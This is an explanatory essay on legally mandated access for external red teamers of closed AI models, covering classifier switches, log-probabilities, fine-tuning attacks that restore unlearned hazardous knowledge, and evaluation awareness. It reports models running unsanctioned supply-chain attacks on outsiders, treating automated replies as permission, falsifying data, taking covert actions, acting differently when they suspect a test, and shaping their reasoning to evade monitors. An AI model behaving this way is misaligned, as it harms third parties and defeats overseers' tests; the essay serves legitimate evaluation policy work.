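# Mandatory API access for external red teaming of AI models

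## What external testers can reach, and what a mandate would change

External red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. They look for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. If anyone can download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), outsiders can run any tests they can afford. The most capable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, which means their weights stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders send text to these models and get text back through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the requests and receive the answers.

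Developers also run non-public interfaces, which give chosen testers functions or model versions that ordinary customers do not get. The developer usually decides who those testers are, what they may do and for how long. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who give more access typically do so under custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. A legal mandate would take some of these decisions about access away from the developer.

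Interest in such mandates grew quickly in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Supporters usually argue that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than the developer's own staff and bring other expertise. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build.

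### One refusal and its possible causes

When a tester asks a public chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily and it replies that it cannot help, the tester learns what an ordinary user would see. The tester still doesn't know whether the model could have answered, because at least four things could have produced that reply.

When a chatbot refuses a question about dangerous biology, the model may lack the ability to give a useful answer anyway. Or it may have the knowledge but have gone through refusal training, in which the developer trains it to turn down harmful requests. The refusal may also come from the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer or the chatbot's operator places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. Finally, the exchange may have been blocked by a safety classifier, a separate filter that stops dangerous requests before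 they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. The model may therefore have written a full answer that nobody outside saw.

These cases can look identical on the chat page, but they carry very different risks. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) gains an attacker nothing if the model lacks the ability, but if the classifier is the only obstacle, getting past it gives the attacker the whole answer.

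Public APIs sometimes give customers a little more information about what caused a refusal. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* describes how the Claude API returns the stop reason "refusal", with a category and an explanation, when a classifier intervenes in a streamed answer. But the label does not show what the model would have written with the classifier off, and it does not help with a refusal in which no classifier took part.

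To go further, the tester has to remove the layers one at a time, and the developer controls all of them. Switching off the classifier shows how the system responds without it. Reading the system prompt shows whether an instruction there could explain the refusal, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Using a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, removes refusals caused by that training. The tester can also learn from the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from customers or summarise. It may show that the model made a competent plan and then decided to withhold it, or that the model was confused.

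If the helpful-only version still fails at a task with no filter in front of it, that is evidence that the model can't do the task, but weaker evidence than it seems. The tester may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. To rule out evaluation awareness, testers need to examine the numbers the model computes internally as it produces its text, not just the text itself.

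Log-probabilities are the most accessible of these numbers. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question with probability 0.001. A tester who can only sample answers has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing that option in 1,000 independent tries. A tester with log-probabilities needs only one request, which returns ln 0.001, or about −6.9, for that option. For a longer answer, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, because the probability of the whole string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The sum covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, so log-probabilities save the most requests when answers are short.

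Activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, require deeper access. Testers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in them. Charnock and colleagues note that probes may help identify a model that is deliberately underperforming.

### Degrees of access

Auditors describe levels of access with terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations. White-box access means seeing and changing everything, including the weights. The paper adds a new category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

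A tester with "de facto white-box" access can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. An API could in principle offer this access, so a law could require very deep testing without requiring the developer to hand over the weights.

Researchers disagree about what grey-box access includes. Casper and colleagues say it does not allow fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on data the tester chooses, while Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data as a grey-box method. A contract or statute that promised "grey-box access" without defining it would leave room for dispute over whether testers could use fine-tuning, one of their most useful tools.

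Routing deeper functions through a controlled interface is called structured access. Shevlane (2022) introduced the idea in *Structured access* as an alternative to releasing models openly. The developer controls how users interact with the system, restricts what they can do with it, and prevents them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or copying it. An ordinary commercial API fits that description. People who work on external testing have since come to use the term more narrowly, for an interface that offers selected outsiders more than the commercial product does while the weights stay with the developer. The concept is now used to argue for giving some users more access.

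### What researchers lacked in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) give the most systematic early account of what outsiders need. They recorded how the teams behind 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 had accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and a "meta" category for training data, earlier snapshots, related models and technical documentation.

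In 32 of the 66 papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model. Another 22 papers studied open-source models, and only 6 relied on an API alone. Industry researchers had internal access in 26 of their 37 papers, compared with 1 of 18 for academics. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making systems behave as users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) relied on an API alone.

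These counts come from a sample tilted towards in-house work, because Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The counts also cover only finished papers, so they leave out projects that researchers dropped for lack of access. The interviews partly fill that gap. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, described access as a deciding factor in which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, then learned from credible sources that the developer had not, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

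The interviewees thought plain sampling was sufficient for many evaluations of models at the time, because most evaluations looked only at behaviour. Evaluation was also the field that used APIs most, with 5 of its 15 papers relying on them alone. The interviewees expected evaluations to need more access as models became more capable, and they were speaking in 2023, before developers sold models that reason at length in hidden text. Still, the study supports the view that access should match the question, not the claim that every useful test needs a model's internals. Interpretability research needs deeper access. One interviewee said that researchers in that field would need everything, and the group disagreed about whether an interface could ever serve them without revealing the architecture.

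Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" with five features that the commercial ones lacked or offered only in part:

- clear information about which model a researcher is using and how the developer trained it
- logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning
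- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Testers can repeat a test only if the model version is stable. If a developer changes a model without changing its name, earlier results can become misleading, and outside testers may have no way of noticing.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

By 2026 the discussion had moved from research in general to testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and rules had begun to mention access. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what "appropriate" means. They distinguish three things that people tend to conflate: what the evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

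The information developers give evaluators can range from bare assurances to complete internal reports and test transcripts. As an example of a bare assurance, OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The difference matters because a developer may report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, and an evaluator who reads the full record can tell.

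Practice falls furthest short on testing time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly find obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. However, longer windows can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators will have tested a substantially different model from the one released.

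From these ingredients they build three access levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box API, checkpoints from training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design of the safeguards, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
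| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds tool and sampling settings, description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to classifiers | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

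(Gradients, in the last row, are the signals that tell a training process how to adjust each weight.)

AL1 is more generous than its description as "black-box model access and minimal information" suggests. It includes the helpful-only version, the raw reasoning and the ability to switch off the classifiers, none of which a public chatbot offers. With those and the system prompt, a tester could work through most of the possible causes of the refused pathogen question. AL2 mainly adds a better estimate of what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities. The scheme is also inconsistent about time, since AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum although the accompanying text describes longer windows for AL2.

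Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for large developers that manage the security risks of deeper access. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models. They relied on public documents, so private arrangements may give evaluators more access than they found.

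A developer also cannot freely substitute one kind of access for another. Log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short testing period, because they give more reliable results from fewer samples. But documents cannot replace access to the model's internals when the problem is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Extensive internal results are also of little use to an evaluator who has four days to read them.

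### Three duties that go by one name

The levels describe how deep access goes, but a law also has to settle who gets it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats these as separate choices and distinguishes several groups of possible users, including governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors, researchers and the general public. "Mandatory access" can refer to at least three different duties, which benefit different groups.

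A law may require a developer to open its model to a regulator and to experts the regulator appoints. The great strength of this arrangement is that the state, its technical institutes and the specialists it calls in need no invitation from the developer, but it does nothing for outside testers whom the regulator has not chosen. The EU's AI Act contains such a power. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes the EU's AI Office as having access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, but this short news article seems to confuse the Act's categories of AI and is a weak source for the details.

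A law may instead oblige the developer to engage an outside evaluator. This serves the specialist firms and non-profits that test models under contract, which the large developers already use voluntarily. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), endorses third-party assessments "where appropriate", and a mandate would mostly remove the developers' discretion to decide when that is. It would not by itself make the evaluator independent. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose auditing bills became law in September 2026, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which can create a conflict of interest.

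Some proposals go further and call for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first. But Anthropic said the details of what its evaluators could access were still under discussion, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One proposed standard is access parity, which means external evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used.

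The remaining option is a duty to admit vetted independent researchers, who choose their own questions and do not work for the developer or the regulator. This would serve academics and civil society groups, who were dropping projects according to the 2023 interviews. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues for giving them structured access so that more people, including social scientists and ethicists, could examine industry models, and recommends standard protocols for granting it. Vetting the researchers is the hard part. Bucknall and Trager suggested giving the more sensitive functions only to researchers who have earned more trust, with a board independent of the company's own research deciding case by case. They acknowledged that someone would still have to define what counts as research.

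A safe harbour is a more modest measure, a promise or rule that good-faith testers will not be sued or lose their accounts for testing. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours for testers who follow established good practice. A safe harbour gives testers no new access, so a protected researcher may still get only an unexplained refusal on a chat page.

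The same can happen under any of the three duties if the law specifies who does the testing but lets the developer choose the interface. A company required only to hire an evaluator could comply by issuing an ordinary API key a few days before launch. The evaluator would ask the model the pathogen question, receive the refusal, and be no better able than the public to find out what caused it.

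## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Four non-public functions would tell the evaluator more than a refusal does. With a classifier switch and a helpful-only version, the evaluator can measure each safeguard separately. Fine-tuning on the tester's own data can show that an ability which seems absent is only suppressed. Log-probabilities put a number on answers that the model almost never gives. (Editing a model's reasoning or steering its activations goes further, and matters most when a model recognises a test.)

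### Measuring the model and the filter separately

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts, and a filter stops 99 of every 100 such answers. If the filter's misses have nothing to do with the model's lapses, the two rates multiply, and a dangerous answer reaches the public once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can switch both layers on and off has four different systems to test:

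| | Classifiers on | Classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | What the public gets: 1 failure in 10,000 | The model's own refusals: 1 failure in 100 |
| Helpful-only version | The filter alone: 1 failure in 100 | The model's ability, with nothing in the way |

(The figure for the filter assumes that the helpful-only version always answers.)

Testing the system the public gets, with its filter on, takes far more attempts than testing the model with the filter off. A tester who makes n attempts without a failure can rule out a failure rate of p, with 95% confidence, once (1 − p)^n drops below 0.05, which happens at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the filter on therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, while ruling out 1 in 100 with it off takes about 300.

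For short chat questions, 30,000 attempts may be feasible, although Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits on the commercial product can keep testers from getting statistically significant results. For long autonomous tasks, that many attempts is impractical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network. The median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 would cost about $5 million.

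Testing the two layers separately takes only about 600 attempts. If neither layer fails, the tester can multiply the upper limits on their failure rates to rule out a public failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Confidence in that result is about 90% instead of 95%, because either test result could be wrong.

To test the filter, the tester needs about 300 dangerous answers to run through it. The standard model produces one in every 100 attempts, so collecting 300 takes 30,000 attempts and saves nothing. A helpful-only version produces them in about 300 attempts. If a law gave testers a way to turn off the classifier but no helpful-only version, they could measure the model with relatively few attempts, but they would need another source of dangerous text to measure the filter.

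Multiplying the two failure rates also assumes that the layers fail independently, and attackers have reason to look for prompts that defeat both. Suppose a particular disguise still gets a dangerous answer from the model once in 100 attempts, but the filter misses half of those answers. The public failure rate for that attack is then 1 in 200, fifty times the estimate. Testers can check for this by running the filter on answers produced by successful attacks, as well as on answers from the helpful-only version. They can do none of this without a switch. Casper and colleagues complained in 2024 that black-box audits prevent auditors from studying input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

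### The probability of an answer nobody has seen

Some dangerous answers are so rare that even 30,000 attempts would probably miss them. If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.3, given the earlier ones, the probability of that exact answer is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. In log-probabilities, the tester adds ln 0.3 ten times and gets about −12.

A tester who could only sample would need around 170,000 attempts, on average, to see that answer once, and about half a million attempts without seeing it to rule out a rate that high. With log-probabilities, one request is enough, provided the interface can score an answer the tester supplies. An interface that reports log-probabilities only for the tokens the model chose would not show how likely the model was to give a different answer.

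The score covers only one wording, so it is a lower bound on the chance that the model produces the dangerous content in any form. If the model could phrase the same instructions in 1,000 other ways, each as likely as the first, the chance of getting them in some form would be about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. A tester who reported the risk as 6 in a million would understate it by a factor of a thousand. For open-ended answers such as essays, plans and code, the score may be far below the true chance, so sampling remains the better tool.

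When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning text before it, so a score taken after one chain of thought holds only for that chain. To estimate the overall probability, the tester has to sample many chains and average the scores. This takes more than a single request, but still less compute than sampling until the answer itself appears. Developers also have reason to be careful with this function, since log-probabilities can leak details of a model's architecture.

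### Fine-tuning and suppressed abilities

Casper and colleagues made an early case for fine-tuning access in a 2024 review, which drew on results from many earlier papers and included no new experiments. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of closed models had only black-box access and limited documentation.

Its central argument is that finding a prompt that draws out a dangerous answer proves the failure exists, but finding none proves much less, because nobody can try every prompt. Developers try to remove harmful abilities with further training, but earlier studies had found that training on a small number of new examples could bring those abilities back. Fine-tuning would let an auditor look for such abilities directly. Casper and colleagues also warned that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying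 flaw.

Some of the review's evidence both supports and weakens the case for giving evaluators access to a model's internals. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the time, by using the internals of an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Access to internals clearly helped them, but they did not need the internals of the model they were attacking. A review of this kind also cannot establish how much more an evaluator would find with fine-tuning than with good prompts.

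Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured that difference. They took Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology with eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose one body of knowledge and keep the rest. They saved eight versions per method and added one released by another team, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights, several of them by fine-tuning.

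The yardstick was a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
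| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting had the best overall score for removing the knowledge without harming the rest of the model. Tampering recovered 40 percentage points against it, but an evaluator limited to prompts would have gained only two and might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The fine-tuning took little effort, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the fine-tuning well, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text, so their resistance is of little use.

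The models probably regained little of their score by learning the material afresh from the biology papers in the fine-tuning data. There were too few examples to teach much of the subject, and the recovered scores levelled off around the original model's 70%.

Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can be used to estimate the success of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters for closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The team then tried a private attack from AISI that most of the authors could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65, so it usually gives a good cautious estimate of the worst that prompts can do. Adding tampering results to prompt results also modestly improved predictions of the worst case, raising the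 correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

These results all come from versions of one small model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. In a parallel experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering got past every refusal method. Nine models were too few, however, to show whether tampering results predict prompt results. The finding that suppressed abilities come back has some support from AISI, which reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, but one that did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

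A tester needs a baseline to use the method on a closed model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes comparing the same safety measurements before and after fine-tuning. The tester should also compare general ability, because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it looks safe. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of stress test, scores harmfulness and general usefulness after each attack.

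Fine-tuning also lets outside testers check whether the developer's helpful-only version brings out the model's full ability. Testers who have only that version have to trust that it does.

### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI used the classifier switch in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026. These tests examined what the model would choose to do more than what it could do. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult security challenges with a defined target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. One option was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. This would have meant attacking software maintainers who had nothing to do with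 the exercise.

Other language models simulated the tools, the websites and the maintainers' replies. The team used a model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run. In most scenarios, the model being tested began with a summary of work already done, so the team could observe a late stage of a long task without running the whole task.

Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have given higher rates. But the scenarios were meant to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often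 Astra would do it in ordinary use.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had elicited the most unsanctioned action from Astra in early testing. Astra took such action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. When the team added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on loose instructions, though some persisted when they were clear. In 82% of runs in these scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs. The raw chain of thought, which OpenAI also made available to AISI, shows that it sometimes did so after noting that the message was automated.

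Souly and colleagues ran every evaluation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so the study has no comparison with them on. They write only that the safeguards would likely have blocked much of the behaviour. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios on eight recent models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, again with the cyber classifiers deactivated for every model.

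Multiplying 29.2% by a filter's miss rate, as in the worked example, can't fill the gap. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a classifier that checks each one has several chances to stop it. But some steps, such as posting a polite comment or contributing harmless code, may look innocent on their own. The true rate could be higher or lower than that product, and only a test with the classifiers on would show which.

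The comparison between models is more useful, because all three ran without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's external test produced the opposite ranking, with Astra, the newer model, behaving worse. Both results can be right, since everyday coding is very different from a security challenge in which every permitted route has failed. The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra behaved as it did because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

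### The stripped model and the product

Developers can object that customers use a system with refusals, classifiers and monitoring, not the model these testers examined, and that a regulator who wants to know how dangerous that system is should test that system. AISI concedes much of this. After its July 2026 cyber tests, it wrote that testing with the classifiers off does not reflect how companies offer these models to the public, according to a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

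Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, on a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results are a poor forecast of what a criminal could do with a ChatGPT subscription, because AISI had disabled the safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

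Still, the objection is weaker than it seems, because the test was meant to measure ability and active classifiers would have spoiled the measurement. If a classifier had stopped the attack early, AISI would have learned that the classifier worked, but not how far the model could have gone. OpenAI also runs its own jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, and states that these tests measure only one layer of its defences. Outside testers who ask for the classifiers to be turned off are therefore asking for conditions that OpenAI's own testers already use.

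The main reply is that safeguards can fail, and the harm then depends on what the underlying model can do. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A rate such as 1 in 10,000 is an average over attempts, so it is a poor measure of the risk once somebody has found a prompt that works nearly every time.

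Safeguards also change from version to version. In its safety documentation for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in some respects and that it adjusted the models' refusals in response. If a developer loosens a filter after a test of the complete product, the result is out of date, but a result for the underlying model still holds as long as the model stays the same.

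A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without any classifier. Open models also tend to reach comparable abilities, and their users can remove the safeguards themselves. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models matched, on cyber tasks, closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If that pattern holds, testing a closed model with its safeguards off roughly shows what anyone will be able to run within a year.

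A classifiers-off result is still not a failure rate for the product. The developers are right that the public system needs its own test, and a mandate that provided only a stripped model would not allow one. Testers need access with the classifiers on and with them off, and they should report which setting they used. For the ten scenarios that elicited the most misbehaviour from Astra, a classifiers-on comparison would take AISI another 50 runs. If all 50 were clean, AISI could rule out a failure rate above about 6% in those scenarios. That limit is coarse, but the only public statement on the matter so far is that the safeguards would "likely" have blocked much of the behaviour.

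## Testing models that recognise a test

AISI's supply-chain test did not establish whether GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders because it had noticed that they were fake. AISI reported in OpenAI's system card that Astra's chain of thought often raised the possibility of a simulation and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI also noted that models from other developers had gone out of scope after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated. A model that mentions a simulation during a test may therefore act the same way in a real environment.

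Testers who see only inputs and outputs have even less to go on. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it treats the situation as real, and in 2% when it treats it as a test. If it treats half of the testers' runs as tests, they will record a rate of 11%, while the rate in public use will be closer to 20%. Even 30,000 runs would not correct this, because they would only measure the 11% more precisely.

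Testers cannot simply assume that a model behaves worse outside the test either, because awareness can also make it look worse than it is. OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the text, perhaps because it took the warning itself for a trick. The test matched the real cases only approximately, and the comparison covered only six models.

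Even with ordinary access, testers can tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show how often the model recognises a test without being told.

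### Editing the reasoning of o3

Testers who can see a model's raw chain of thought can at least count the runs in which it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, with visible reasoning for two of them. Astra stated that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo compared the 41.1% with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

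In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions that another developer's outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment for the same reason.

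To find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, testers have to hold the situation fixed and change only the model's reasoning about it. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test does not show this. Comparing those runs with the others mixes the effect of awareness with the effect of temptation, because the runs that mention a test may also be the ones with the most obvious temptation to misbehave.

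Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They removed test-aware remarks from its reasoning, or inserted them, and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives these results:

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions without the change | Covert actions with the change |
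|---|---|---|
| Removing test-aware reasoning | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserting test-aware reasoning | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing statements of test awareness from o3's reasoning nearly doubled its rate of misbehaviour, and inserting them cut the rate by about a quarter. Editing a model's reasoning could disturb it whatever the edit contained, but if the disturbance alone made o3 behave worse, insertion should have raised the rate too. The effects differ in size, at 11 points for removal and 6 for insertion, so the experiment gives no single figure for how much awareness restrained o3. It also gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a newer model.

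To run the experiment, testers need to be able to read the model's reasoning and write into it. A public API that returns a summary of the reasoning allows neither, and a law that guaranteed only read access to the chain of thought would still not be enough.

Changing the prompt is a poor substitute. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 35 open models. Telling the models that a situation was real lowered their average compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 points, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8. If these statements simply switched off and on the models' belief that they were being tested, they should have had opposite effects.

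### Awareness that never reaches the text

If a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, deleting that remark does not remove whatever in the activations produced it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which leaves nothing to delete.

Anthropic measured this for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It ran automated audits, in which other models set up situations that might lead the model to misbehave, and excluded transcripts where the scenario itself mentioned evaluation. It then checked each of the model's turns in two ways. A grader looked for explicit mentions of a test in the text. An "activation verbaliser", a model that turns activations into short descriptions in words, looked for signs of awareness just before each reply began. (Researchers can train a verbaliser together with a second model that tries to rebuild the activations from the description,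 which rewards descriptions that keep the information.)

About 83% of turns showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. Apollo Research reports that the awareness was stated in 0.8% of turns and unstated in 6.5%. The small remainder may be turns in which both checks found awareness, which Anthropic's breakdown lists as a separate category. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found roughly one in eight of the aware turns.

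In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation. Even a tester who read the full chain of thought would have taken the refusal as sincere. It may still have been sincere, since recognising a test doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have bought the uranium.

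The verbaliser can be wrong, so Anthropic also ran it on about 2,700 turns from its staff's real coding sessions. It found unstated awareness in seven of them, or roughly 0.3%, which suggests that it does not flag awareness indiscriminately. However, coding sessions are much calmer than the audits, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with high stakes. In the audits, only 6.5% of turns showed unstated awareness, but nearly 29% of conversations contained at least one such turn. Anthropic later reported significant awareness in Mythos 5 as well, which the model again did not always state.

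OpenAI has a related problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, states that the model is less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra's reasoning is also more often empty or nearly empty, and the model can do more tasks without writing any reasoning.

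Astra is also better at shaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models, for example, to write their reasoning only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Among reasoning chains of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to leave out a suspicion that it is being tested.

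OpenAI says that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it told Astra to try, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It still concludes that the results make auditing methods beyond the chain of thought more important.

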